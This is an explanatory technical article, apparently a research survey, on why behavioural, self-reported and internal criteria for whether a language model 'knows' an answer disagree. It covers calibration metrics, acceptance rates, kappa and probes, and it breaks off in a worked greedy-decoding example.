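# Why behavioral, self-reported and internal definitions of what a language model knows disagree

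## What does it mean to label a question as known?

Researchers often need to sort questions into those whose answers a given language model knows and those whose answers it does not. They do this with a criterion, a procedure that takes a model and a question and returns the label "known" or "unknown". Some criteria grade the model's answers, while others use the confidence the model states when asked, or numbers inside the model. These criteria often return different labels for the same model and questions. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods and found one pair that agreed on only 7% of the questions in a test set.

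### From a question to a graded answer

A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is then a product. For a question q and an answer a that consists of the tokens a₁ to aₙ,

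P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same question always gets the same answer. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so repeated runs can give different answers. The temperature, T, sets how random the draw is. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, these stay the same at T = 1 and become about 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5. As T approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

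The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called hidden activations, and transforms that list layer by layer. The model in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) has 2,560 activations per token at each layer. A final matrix converts the last layer's activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores become the next-token probabilities. Reading the activations requires a copy of the model's weights, the parameters it learned in training. Customers of a commercial service usually see only text, and sometimes token probabilities.

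To grade an answer, researchers compare it with a gold answer, the reference answer that comes with the dataset, but their methods of comparison differ. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) required an exact match. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) looked for the gold answer anywhere in the response and also used ChatGPT to check. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used a second language model to judge each answer against the gold one. If the gold answer is "Paris", the response "The city of Paris" fails the first test and should pass the other two. A question's label can therefore depend on the grader, even when the criterion for calling it known stays the same.

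### The criteria

To see how the criteria differ, suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. Its greedy answer is "Sydney", and of 20 sampled answers, 16 are "Sydney" and four are "Canberra".

Greedy correctness labels a question as known if the greedy answer is correct, so here the label is "unknown". *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) uses this criterion because it is fast and gives the same result on every run. The paper calls it a heuristic indicator, since another way of decoding might produce a better answer.

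Sampling many answers yields two quantities that are easy to confuse, partly because "consistency" can refer to either. Sampling accuracy is the share of sampled answers that are correct. Sampling agreement is the extent to which the sampled answers agree with one another, right or wrong. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, compute both from the same k samples and change only the answer that the samples have to match:

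sampling accuracy = (number of samples that match the gold answer) / k

sampling agreement = (number of samples that match the greedy answer) / k

In the Australian case, accuracy is 4/20 = 0.2 and agreement is 16/20 = 0.8. For a question with a single correct answer, the two are equal whenever the greedy answer is correct. When it is wrong, no sample can count towards both, so they add up to at most 1, and accuracy must be low when agreement is high. Ni and colleagues found that the two rise and fall together across questions, but that the model is generally overconfident when agreement is used to measure its confidence. Part of this overconfidence follows from the definitions, because agreement cannot be lower than accuracy when the greedy answer is also the most common sampled answer.

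A model's answers to a question are sometimes unanimous and wrong. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models from different families 100 trivia questions and sampled three more answers to each. All three additional answers supported the mistake in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. These counts are too small to show much more than that unanimous errors occur.

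Agreement can also be measured without a greedy answer. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) uses the entropy of the sampled answers, u = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of samples that give answer j. The entropy is 0 when all samples agree and increases as the answers vary more.

Verbalized confidence is how sure the model says it is when asked. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model a question with its earlier answer and asks it to reply, without any reasoning, with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (a probability of 0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). Other researchers ask for a number from 0 to 100.

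P(True) is partly a self-report and partly an output probability, because the prompt asks the model to assess an answer but the researcher reads the next-token probabilities instead of letting the model write a reply. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and record the probability of the token for "True". *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of several spellings of each word, with and without a leading space or capitals, because models split text into tokens differently. Chen and colleagues use the same method before any answer exists, asking whether the model is capable of answering the question and recording the probability of "Yes".

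Kadavath and colleagues also introduced the P(IK) head ("IK" for "I know"), an extra output added to the network and trained to predict, from the question alone, the probability that the model will answer correctly. They fine-tuned the whole network together with the new output, so the network that produces the score differs slightly from the one whose answers it predicts. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses the name "P(IK)" for something else, an estimate from repeated sampling without a trained head.

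An activation probe does not change the model. Researchers run the model on many questions, record the activations at a chosen layer and token, and fit a small classifier that predicts correctness from them. Most use a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also tried small neural networks as probes and found little or no improvement in predicting success under standard decoding.

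The position where the probe is applied matters more for what the label means. A question-only probe uses the activations after the question and before the first token of an answer, as in *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025). An answer-level probe uses the activations after a question and a candidate answer, and scores that candidate. The *Inside-Out* experiments use an answer-level probe to look for hidden knowledge, which means that scores from activations rank correct answers better than any output probability does.

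| Criterion | What it reads | Gold answer | Model's weights | What it judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy correctness | The greedy answer | For labelling | No | The question, through one answer |
| Sampling accuracy | Many sampled answers | For labelling | No | The question |
| Sampling agreement | Many sampled answers | Not at all | No | The question |
| Verbalized confidence | The model's statement about itself | Not at all | No | Usually a proposed answer |
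| P(True) | The probability of the token "True" | Not at all | No, but it needs token probabilities | A proposed answer |
| P(IK) head | The internal state after the question, in a fine-tuned model | For training | Yes | The question |
| Question-only probe | Activations after the question | For training | Yes | The question |
| Answer-level probe | Activations after the question and a candidate answer | For training | Yes | A proposed answer |

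The criteria differ most in the gold-answer column. Greedy correctness and sampling accuracy measure whether the model answers correctly, so they need a gold answer for every question they label. Sampling agreement needs none because it measures whether the model's answer is consistent across samples. Verbalized confidence records whether the model's output expresses certainty, and P(True) is a similar self-report, read from the probability the model assigns to its answer being true. A probe is trained on other questions with gold answers and tests whether correctness can be decoded from the activations. The P(IK) head is similar to a probe, but training it also changes the activations.

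For the Australian question, the model can be wrong, be settled on its wrong answer, "Sydney", and call that answer "highly likely" to be right, while a probe gives it a low score. These four findings are compatible and can all come from instruments that work correctly. Disagreement arises when four researchers each use a different one of them to decide whether the question is "known". Some papers use separate terms for separate findings. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts that a model has encoded from facts that it knows, and calls an encoded fact that the model cannot produce a recall failure.

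### Thresholds, ranking and calibration

All these criteria except greedy correctness, which is already a yes or a no, produce a graded score, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a question counts as known. That choice can greatly change the acceptance rate (the share of questions labelled as known). In the 2024 study, Gekhman and colleagues put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S with ten different prompts, and took one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers per prompt. Requiring every greedy answer to be correct gives an acceptance rate of 24%. Requiring at least one correct greedy answer raises it to 47%, and requiring at least one correct answer of either kind among the 170 raises it to 64%.

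Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40% of its samples. Kadavath and colleagues usually set the threshold at 0.5, which makes the question unknown. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, they sometimes lowered it to 0.25 because few problems scored above 0.5, and that threshold would make the question known. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, would probably exclude the question, because they take one greedy answer and five samples and keep only questions where all six answers are correct (known) or none is (unknown).

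Thresholds also make labels sensitive to small changes in scores near the cutoff. When Meyer and colleagues asked for confidence in the same answers using differently worded but equivalent prompts, the scores changed by only 0.04 to 0.08 on average, but 4% to 9% of the labels flipped at a threshold of 0.8.

This literature often uses two measures of quality, AUROC and calibration, which assess different things. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and how often the answers are correct. It is usually summarized by the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions into bins by size, finds the gap between the average prediction and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages those gaps, weighting each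 bin by its number of predictions.

Six answers, three right and three wrong, show the difference. Signal A gives the right ones 0.97, 0.95 and 0.91, and the wrong ones 0.93, 0.92 and 0.90. Signal B gives every answer 0.5.

There are nine ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. Signal A scores the right answer higher in seven of them, so its AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Signal B ties every time, and a tie counts as half, so its AUROC is 0.5. However, B is better calibrated. All of A's scores fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0, where the average prediction is 0.93 but half the answers are right, so its ECE is 0.43. B always predicts 0.5 and half the answers are right, so its ECE is 0. B is perfectly calibrated even though it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) objects to ECE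 for this weakness. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the prediction and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. It reflects both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, but B still scores better here, with 0.25 against A's 0.42.

With a threshold of 0.8, Signal A labels all six answers as known and Signal B labels none, but this total disagreement is very little evidence of what either signal has picked up. At a threshold of 0.94, A labels only two answers as known, both correct, and its AUROC is unchanged. Researchers can fit the threshold on questions with gold answers, as Zhao and colleagues did with 1,000 questions set aside per dataset. But then gold answers are needed to turn a score into a label, even if the score itself was computed without them.

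Interpreting an AUROC also requires a baseline and a definition of the positive cases. The code-correctness probe reached 0.881 at predicting whether a model's first attempt at a programming task would pass its tests. Prompt length alone reached 0.657, so that is a fairer baseline than 0.5. The choice of positive cases introduces a second criterion. Kadavath and colleagues score their P(IK) head against whether sampling accuracy exceeds 0.5, while Chen and colleagues score theirs against greedy correctness. In either case, a high AUROC means that one criterion predicts another.

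The ranking of signals can depend on the measure used to compare them. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested three signals on the answers of OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini to 50 questions from GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Sampling agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for verbalized confidence and 0.19 for P(True)), but verbalized confidence was better for choosing which answers to withhold first. With 50 questions, all of these differences are within the margin of error, and the paper recommends none of the three as the sole basis for declining to answer.

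### What the labels decide

Researchers use the labels to train models. Zhang and colleagues fine-tune a model on questions, each followed by the gold answer and then "I am sure" or "I am unsure". In one version, the ending depends on whether the model's own answer matched the gold answer, so a model that answers "Sydney" to the Australian question is trained on "Canberra. I am unsure". In another version, it depends on the entropy of ten sampled answers, and the more uncertain half of the questions get "I am unsure". A model that mostly repeats "Sydney" has low entropy on that question and may well learn "Canberra. I am sure". Splitting the questions in half also fixes the acceptance rate at 50%, regardless of how much the model knows.

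Yang and colleagues replace the answer to each unknown question with an apology for not being able to answer. They use sampling accuracy to decide which questions are unknown. To check whether the trained model has become too cautious, they count how often it declines questions that the original model answered correctly at temperature 0 (greedy correctness). A model that follows its training labels exactly can still score worse on this test, because the two criteria can classify the same question differently.

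The definition of "known" used to label training data can have a large effect on a model's behaviour. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same 4-billion-parameter model on texts filtered to remove claims it did not know. One method kept a claim if the model had generated it and outside evidence supported it. Another kept a claim if the model could recall it in answer to several differently worded questions. When asked for biographies of 500 people, the model trained with the first method refused six times, and the model trained with the second refused 252 times. The second model made fewer supported claims (2,561 against 3,663), but a larger share of its claims were supported (56% against 42%). The labels may not account for the whole difference, because the first method filtered the model's own responses and the second filtered human-written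 ones.

How questions are labeled also determines which errors count as ignorance. Simhi and colleagues separate wrong answers to questions the model does not know from wrong answers to questions it normally gets right, because the remedies differ. Outside sources or abstention can address the first kind, while the second calls for a better prompt or a change to the model's internal computation. Instructing the model to be factual and precise corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on known questions, depending on the model and the setting, and at most 3.2% of the errors on unknown ones. Some of this difference comes from how the questions were selected, since a question counted as known only if the model had already answered it correctly six times out of six under a neutral prompt. Even so, a team that treated errors on known questions as ignorance would look for outside sources when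 a different prompt would sometimes have been enough.

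## How often do the criteria disagree?

Zhao and colleagues found the 7% agreement mentioned at the beginning when they applied six labelling methods to the same models and multiple-choice questions. They used six open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B and four sizes of Meta's Llama 3. The questions came from MMLU, which tests academic subjects, and HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. From each dataset they took 1,000 questions for fitting thresholds and training a classifier, and another 1,000 for testing.

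A method accepts a question if it labels it as known, and otherwise rejects it. These are the acceptance rates for Mistral-7B, worked out from the abstention rates in the paper's appendix:

| Method | Basis of the label | Accepted, MMLU | Accepted, HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probability of the model's answer, with a fitted threshold | 76.8% | 45.9% |
| Stated probability | Verbalized confidence, with a fitted threshold | 50.5% | 0.6% |
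| Hidden-state classifier | An activation probe | 37.0% | 1.3% |
| Self-reflection | Whether the model calls its own answer true or false | 51.2% | 55.8% |
| More information | Whether the model replies that it needs more information | 86.0% | 93.6% |
| None of the above | Whether the model picks this option when it is added | 93.8% | 93.2% |

Zhao and colleagues compared methods mainly by the share of questions that two methods label the same way. With Mistral-7B on HellaSwag, that share was 7% both for stated probability and "none of the above" and for the hidden-state classifier and "more information". The methods that agreed most were "more information" and "none of the above", at 62% to 89% depending on the setup. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these two draw on a similar signal, and that the classifier agrees less with the rest because it reads hidden states.

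### What an agreement of 7% means

The acceptance rates limit how far two methods can agree. Suppose that one criterion accepts a share a of the questions, another accepts a share b, and both accept a share x. Then both reject a share 1 − a − b + x, and

agreement = 1 − a − b + 2x.

Agreement is at most 1 − |a − b|, because x cannot exceed the smaller of a and b. It is at least |a + b − 1|, because x cannot fall below 0 or below a + b − 1. If the two labels are independent, x is on average ab, and the expected agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

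If one criterion accepts 950 of 1,000 questions and another accepts 50, they agree most when all 50 are among the 950. Both criteria then accept 50 questions and both reject another 50, so they agree on 100, or 10%. If the second criterion accepted 50 questions at random, the expected agreement would be 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%, half a percentage point below the maximum.

The 7% figures are examples of this. Stated probability accepted 0.6% of the HellaSwag questions and "none of the above" accepted 93.2%, so their agreement had to be between 6.2% and 7.4%, with 7.3% expected by chance. For the hidden-state classifier and "more information", the possible range was 5.1% to 7.7%, with 7.5% expected by chance. A rounded 7% is compatible with both the best possible agreement and slightly less than chance, so it gives almost no information about whether the methods accept the same questions.

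One method accepted nearly everything, while another accepted nearly nothing. Mistral-7B answered about 37% of these questions correctly, so neither method's acceptance rate was close to the model's success rate.

The same arithmetic changes how some other results should be read. Stated probability and "none of the above" agreed on 54% of the MMLU questions, where agreement could only have ranged from 44% to 57% and chance would have given 50%. Agreement fell to 7% on HellaSwag, mostly because stated probability went from accepting half the questions to accepting six in a thousand. Zhao and colleagues instead take the drop as a sign of how unstable the methods are.

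The high agreement between "more information" and "none of the above" also looks weaker because both methods accept most questions, so they would often agree by chance. For the four combinations of model and dataset whose abstention rates the appendix lists, chance agreement ranges from 59% to 88%, close to the observed range of 62% to 89%. The comparison is rough because the observed range covers more setups than these four, but a shared signal may explain much less of the agreement than the high acceptance rates do.

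### Disagreement over the threshold and over the ranking

Most criteria consist of a score and a threshold, and two criteria can differ in either. If two scores rank the questions in the same order but have different thresholds, the looser criterion accepts every question that the stricter one accepts. Agreement is then exactly 1 − |a − b|, where a and b are the fractions of questions that each criterion accepts, and moving one threshold until these fractions match removes all the disagreement. If the scores rank the questions in different orders, some disagreement remains even when both criteria accept the same number of questions.

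If two criteria disagree only because of their thresholds, a researcher can resolve the disagreement by changing how much evidence to require, without measuring anything again. But if the scores produce different rankings, no choice of threshold will reconcile them, because at least one score reflects something that the other doesn't.

The usual correction for chance is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

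Kappa is 1 when two sets of labels are identical and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. It can rank two methods in the opposite order from raw agreement. When Zhao and colleagues shuffled the answer options in MMLU and labelled the questions again, "none of the above" gave 93% of them the same label as before, while stated probability did so for only 76%. But "none of the above" accepts about 94% of questions under either order, so chance agreement is 89% and its kappa is between 0.3 and 0.4. Stated probability accepts about half, and its kappa is higher, at about 0.5.

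Unequal thresholds still lower kappa. If one criterion accepts 950 questions and the other accepts 50, kappa is only (0.10 − 0.095)/(1 − 0.095), or about 0.006, even when their scores rank the questions identically. To compare the rankings themselves, researchers can set both criteria to the same acceptance rate or use a rank correlation. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, replaces each score with its position in the order and correlates the positions. It is 1 when the two orders are the same, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when one score tends neither to rise nor to fall as the other rises. It does not depend on the thresholds.

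Zhao and colleagues fitted the thresholds in these experiments by minimizing misclassifications, and some were as high as 0.98, which rejected nearly everything, or as low as 0.01, which accepted nearly everything. This is probably because an extreme threshold can be the best one available for a weak score. For example, Mistral-7B answered about 63% of the HellaSwag questions incorrectly, so rejecting every question labels about 63% of them correctly. A threshold in the middle does better only if the score separates right answers from wrong ones well enough.

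As a safeguard, Zhao and colleagues replaced such thresholds with 0.5. To measure the effect, they compared the labels for original and altered questions using an overlap score, which is stricter than the share of matching labels. The score is the harmonic mean of two ratios: the number of questions accepted both times divided by the number accepted at least once, and the same ratio for rejections. For stated probability on HellaSwag, the new threshold raised the score from 0.05 to 0.48 when the options were shuffled, and from 0.13 to 0.41 when the questions contained a typo. The share of matching labels under typos fell from 87% to 58%, but the earlier 87% was easy to reach because the method rejected almost everything.

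Sometimes the scores differ so much in level that a common threshold cannot work. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probability on the same questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options. For five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than average token probability, and 60 to 78 points higher than accuracy. The pattern did not hold on easier tests. A gap in averages doesn't show whether the two measures rank the questions differently, since adding 40 points to every score leaves the order unchanged.

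Karmakar and Chatterjee also found cases with no label. On three of the five datasets, Mistral-7B almost never stated its confidence in a form their program could read when given one prompt wording. A comparison that drops such cases measures agreement only on questions where the model followed the instructions.

### How far a method agrees with itself

A method that gives unstable labels cannot agree closely with any other, so its agreement with itself is a useful baseline. Zhao and colleagues inserted spaces into MMLU questions, added typos, or shuffled the options so that the correct one always moved. None of these changes should affect what a model knows. Overall, shuffling had the largest effect and extra spaces the smallest. After shuffling, the overlap score was between 0.27 and 0.79 for the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

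For self-reflection with Mistral-7B, 63% of the labels stayed the same. That method accepts about half the questions, so kappa is only about 0.26. Part of the instability comes from changes in the model's answers. Among the questions that the token-probability method accepted both times, Mistral-7B gave the same answer to only 66%. When a criterion judges a particular answer and the answer changes, a new label may be correct.

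Showing the model one solved example could have an even larger effect. In the example for "more information", the answer to whether more information was needed was "No". Mistral-7B had asked for more information on 14% of the MMLU questions, but after the example it asked on at most 1%, and the overlap score fell to 0.04. Zhao and colleagues think the model was copying the pattern of the example, and the acceptance rates fit that explanation.

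Common measures of quality can miss this instability. Abstain F1 combines the share of rejected questions that the model gets wrong with the share of wrong answers that the method catches. For self-reflection, it was 0.50 before and after the small changes to the prompt, although shuffling the options changed more than a third of the labels. The score can stay the same because two sets of labels can contain the same number of mistakes on different questions.

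Consistency did not improve steadily with model size. Across the four Llama models, the token-probability method became slightly more consistent with size, "none of the above" was most consistent at 3 billion parameters and less so at 70 billion, and stated probability and the classifier showed no clear trend. Some of this pattern may come from how the overlap score works. On HellaSwag, the stated-probability method accepted practically every question with the 70-billion-parameter model, whether or not the prompt was altered. Its labels were almost identical each time, but the overlap score was 0 because the few rejections never fell on the same question.

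Agreement between different methods did not rise steadily with model size either. Self-reflection matched the other methods on about half the MMLU questions at 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. With the 8-billion-parameter model, self-reflection accepted 52% of the questions, and a criterion that accepts about half agrees with any unrelated criterion about half the time. The two sets of labels therefore look nearly independent, which is better evidence of a real conflict than the 7%.

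### Do the rankings differ?

Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) made an earlier comparison without thresholds in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*. They tested five kinds of confidence score on eight Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 47 billion parameters, measuring how well each score predicted whether the model's greedy answer to a PopQA question was correct. PopQA questions ask for short facts about people and things of varying popularity.

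They measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarizes the trade-off between precision and recall over all thresholds. Precision is the share of accepted questions that the model answers correctly, and recall is the share of correctly answered questions that the method accepts. The AUPRC of a random ranking is about equal to the share of correct answers, which was between 0.11 and 0.27 here.

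A trained probe was clearly the best predictor for every model. Except on one Falcon model, the other scores were close to chance or below it. These included stated confidence, the probability of "Yes" when the model was asked whether it knew the answer, and agreement among ten samples. Two scores that rank the questions identically must have the same AUPRC, so the probe and the other scores ranked them differently, and moving the thresholds could not have made them agree.

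The comparison favoured the probe, though, because Mahaut and colleagues trained it on about 11,000 PopQA questions, labelled by whether the model had answered them correctly, and gave the other methods no training. They also computed one of the scores from the probability of the question's own words, which is only indirectly related to whether the model can answer. On a separate task, judging whether a given statement was true, stated confidence did about as well as the probe for one instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. Instruction tuning also helped both methods that prompt the model for an assessment.

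Their results with reworded inputs resemble the Abstain F1 result. Each method's AUPRC was fairly stable across paraphrases, but the probe's scores for some individual facts varied widely, with a standard deviation of up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A probe can therefore be about equally accurate on two versions of a test but give some facts very different scores in each.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg measured agreement directly, by correlating the scores with one another, in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. They pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for passing them before seeing the results. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, including a 7-billion-parameter model both before and after instruction tuning. Each model answered 500 questions from each of six sets, which gives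 30 pairings of model and question set, or cells. Three sets required recall of facts (popular PopQA questions, obscure PopQA questions, and SimpleQA) and three required reasoning (GSM8K, easy MATH problems, and hard MATH problems).

They began by testing whether stated confidence is a single quantity. They asked for it in three formats:

- an integer from 0 to 100
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea"
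- a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass

The plan required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair of formats. The actual values were 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and the choice to pass, and −0.07 between numbers and the choice to pass.

The scores varied little, with 13,121 of the 15,000 at 90 or higher. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) summarizes earlier work that found a similar pattern in models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. More than 90% of stated confidences were at or near the maximum, while probes on the same questions reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8. Scores that are almost always high can't rank answers well, which probably explains some of the low correlations.

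The scoring rule does not explain all of the conflict between stated confidence and the decision to pass. Under the rule, passing is the better choice only if the chance of being right is below two thirds. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. This would almost never happen if the models followed the scoring rule and based both the stated number and the decision to pass on the same estimate.

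Larger models may be more consistent. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) correlated the confidence that models stated in response to different prompts and found it more stable in larger models. The prompts differed in wording and numerical scale, which is a smaller change than asking for a decision instead of a number.

Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with an internal signal, a question-only probe. Across all test questions with both signals, the rank correlation between the raw scores was 0.086, or almost no relation. Sampling agreement correlated moderately with the probe in most cells.

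After Ghosh and colleagues calibrated the scores separately in each cell, the pooled correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose to 0.83. They attribute most of the 0.83 to differences in difficulty between sets of questions. If a model gets 80% of one set right and 10% of another, calibration moves both signals towards 0.8 on the first set and towards 0.1 on the second. The signals will then correlate strongly over the two sets together, even if they are unrelated within each. This kind of agreement does not help researchers who label questions within a single dataset.

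The near-zero correlation comes from a single model family, but other families provide similar evidence. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities in machine translation and found little or no rank correlation for Llama3-70B and Aya23. The two kinds of score performed about equally well on that task, so scores can be equally good overall and still disagree on individual cases.

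### Resolution against calibration

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the association between stated and internal confidence separately from the calibration of each against correctness. The Qwen audit shows why both measurements are necessary. Over all available test questions, the calibration errors of stated confidence, sampling agreement and the probe were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037. This was contrary to the plan's prediction of a clear order with sampling agreement best. The difference between the best and the worst was within the margin of error, so the three signals look interchangeable by this measure.

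For a fairer comparison, Ghosh and colleagues took the 842 test questions for which they had all three signals. The models had answered 28% of these correctly. They split the Brier score into three parts, using a formula from weather forecasting:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

This calibration error uses binned predictions, as the ECE does, but averages the squared gaps. Resolution is the average squared gap between the share of right answers in each bin and the overall share, so it is high when a signal sorts the questions into groups with very different success rates. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share. Here it is 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.20, which is also the highest resolution any signal could reach on these questions.

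If a model gets 28% of questions right, a signal that always predicts 0.28 has no calibration error. It also has no resolution, because it puts every question in one bin. Another signal might split the questions into two equal groups, with the model getting 50% right in one and 6% in the other. Each group's accuracy is 22 points from the average, so the resolution is 0.22², or about 0.048.

| Signal on the 842 questions | ECE (10 bins) | Resolution | Brier score |
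|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (five labels) | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Question-only probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Sampling agreement had the worst expected calibration error (ECE), but it had the best Brier score and twice the resolution of stated confidence. Stated confidence was well calibrated mainly because its calibrated values stayed close to the average. Some of its resolution probably comes from differences in difficulty between the ten cells that supplied the 842 questions, since the researchers calibrated each cell separately.

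A threshold can make this lack of spread look like a pattern of disagreement. With a threshold of 0.5, Ghosh and colleagues found 90 questions with low stated confidence and high sampling agreement, and only nine with the reverse. But in eight of the nine cells in this analysis, calibrated stated confidence never crossed 0.5, so it could not count as high. The ratio therefore doesn't show that the models are too modest. Without the threshold, the average difference between the two signals was −0.006. Ghosh and colleagues had predicted that certain kinds of question would make stated confidence too low or too high relative to agreement, but no feature of the questions explained the mismatches within any one cell.

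Ghosh and colleagues trained the probes to predict whether a question's sampled answers would vary more than the median for its cell, not whether they would be correct, so some of the correlation between the probe and sampling agreement is built in. This may also be why sampling agreement did better than the probe here, while Mahaut and colleagues found the opposite with probes trained on correctness.

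Much of what the early layers contribute is also available from the words of the question. On average, a probe first reached an AUROC of 0.65 about 7% of the way through the network for recall questions and 28% for reasoning questions. The comparison at this level of detail was a follow-up outside the registered plan. The researchers then trained a classifier on TF-IDF scores, which count the words in a question and give more weight to rare ones. In nine of the 11 usable recall cells, the probe at the layer where it first reached 0.65 did no better than this classifier. For the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model on popular PopQA questions, the probe reached 0.80 and the classifier 0.84.

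Later layers did better, reaching 0.88 in that case. But the study kept only cells in which some layer beat the word counts, so the best layer's success is partly due to that selection. On grade-school maths problems, the word counts were much weaker, and the probe beat them in all four usable cells. Whether a probe detects knowledge or surface features is a question about probes in general.

The audit used small samples of 100 test questions per cell and compared all three signals in only ten of the 30 cells. The 7-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning almost always used just two of the five confidence labels, so the audit could not run its planned test of what instruction tuning changes.

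### Disagreement with fitted thresholds

Extreme thresholds and unequal acceptance rates explain the 7%, but disagreement persists when researchers choose thresholds more carefully. Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, sorts wrong answers by two signals: whether the model repeats the answer across samples, and whether it has high token-level confidence in the answer. The name comes from the four combinations:

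| | Answers vary between samples | The same answer recurs |
|---|---|---|
| High token-level confidence | Drift | Entrenched |
| Low token-level confidence | Confabulation | Knotted |

Sampling agreement and token-level confidence disagree about "drift" and "knotted" errors. Sampling agreement marks drifting answers as doubtful but not knotted ones, and token-level confidence does the reverse. Both miss entrenched errors.

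Chauhan tested Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash on four sets of short questions. For each score, he chose the threshold that maximizes the share of wrong answers it flags minus the share of right answers it flags. Even with these thresholds, the best consistency score and the best token-level score disagreed on 21% to 42% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and dataset.

For one dataset, HaluEval, the paper gives the share of the 500 answers in each of the four groups, which is enough to calculate the chance-corrected agreement. The token-level score was P(True) for Llama and GPT-4o, and the probability of the answer for Gemini.

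| Model | Same label | Expected by chance | Maximum possible | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 67% | 49% | 88% | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 63% | 98% | 0.43 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 59% | 57% | 83% | 0.05 |

On this dataset, the acceptance rates would allow the signals to agree much more often than they do. For Llama and GPT-4o they agree well above chance but far from fully, and for Gemini they are almost unrelated. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because the scores predicted correctness poorly, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.66. The thresholds are also uncertain. When Chauhan fitted them on one part of the data and applied them to the rest, the share of answers in a group changed by up to 12 percentage points.

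Agreement between two criteria is not evidence that either is right. On 500 questions that have no answer, 88% to 93% of the models' responses were confident fabrications, and most responses fell into the entrenched group, where both signals indicate knowledge. For GPT-4o, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.33 on these questions, so it tended to be higher for fabrications than for acceptable responses.

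## Why can one answer and many samples give different labels?

Switching from greedy decoding to sampling can change the label even though the model and its next-token probabilities stay the same. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, and the most probable first token does not always begin the most probable answer.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is "Boston", a single token with a probability of 0.30. The token "New" has a probability of 0.45 and is followed by "York", "Orleans" or "Haven" with equal probability. The remaining 0.25 is spread over many other wrong answers. Greedy decoding picks "New", the most probable first token, and ends with one of the three wrong cities. Each of these has a probability of 0.45 × 1/3 = 0.15, so the greedy answer is half as probable as "Boston".

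| Criterion | Result for this question | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy correctness | Wrong | Unknown |
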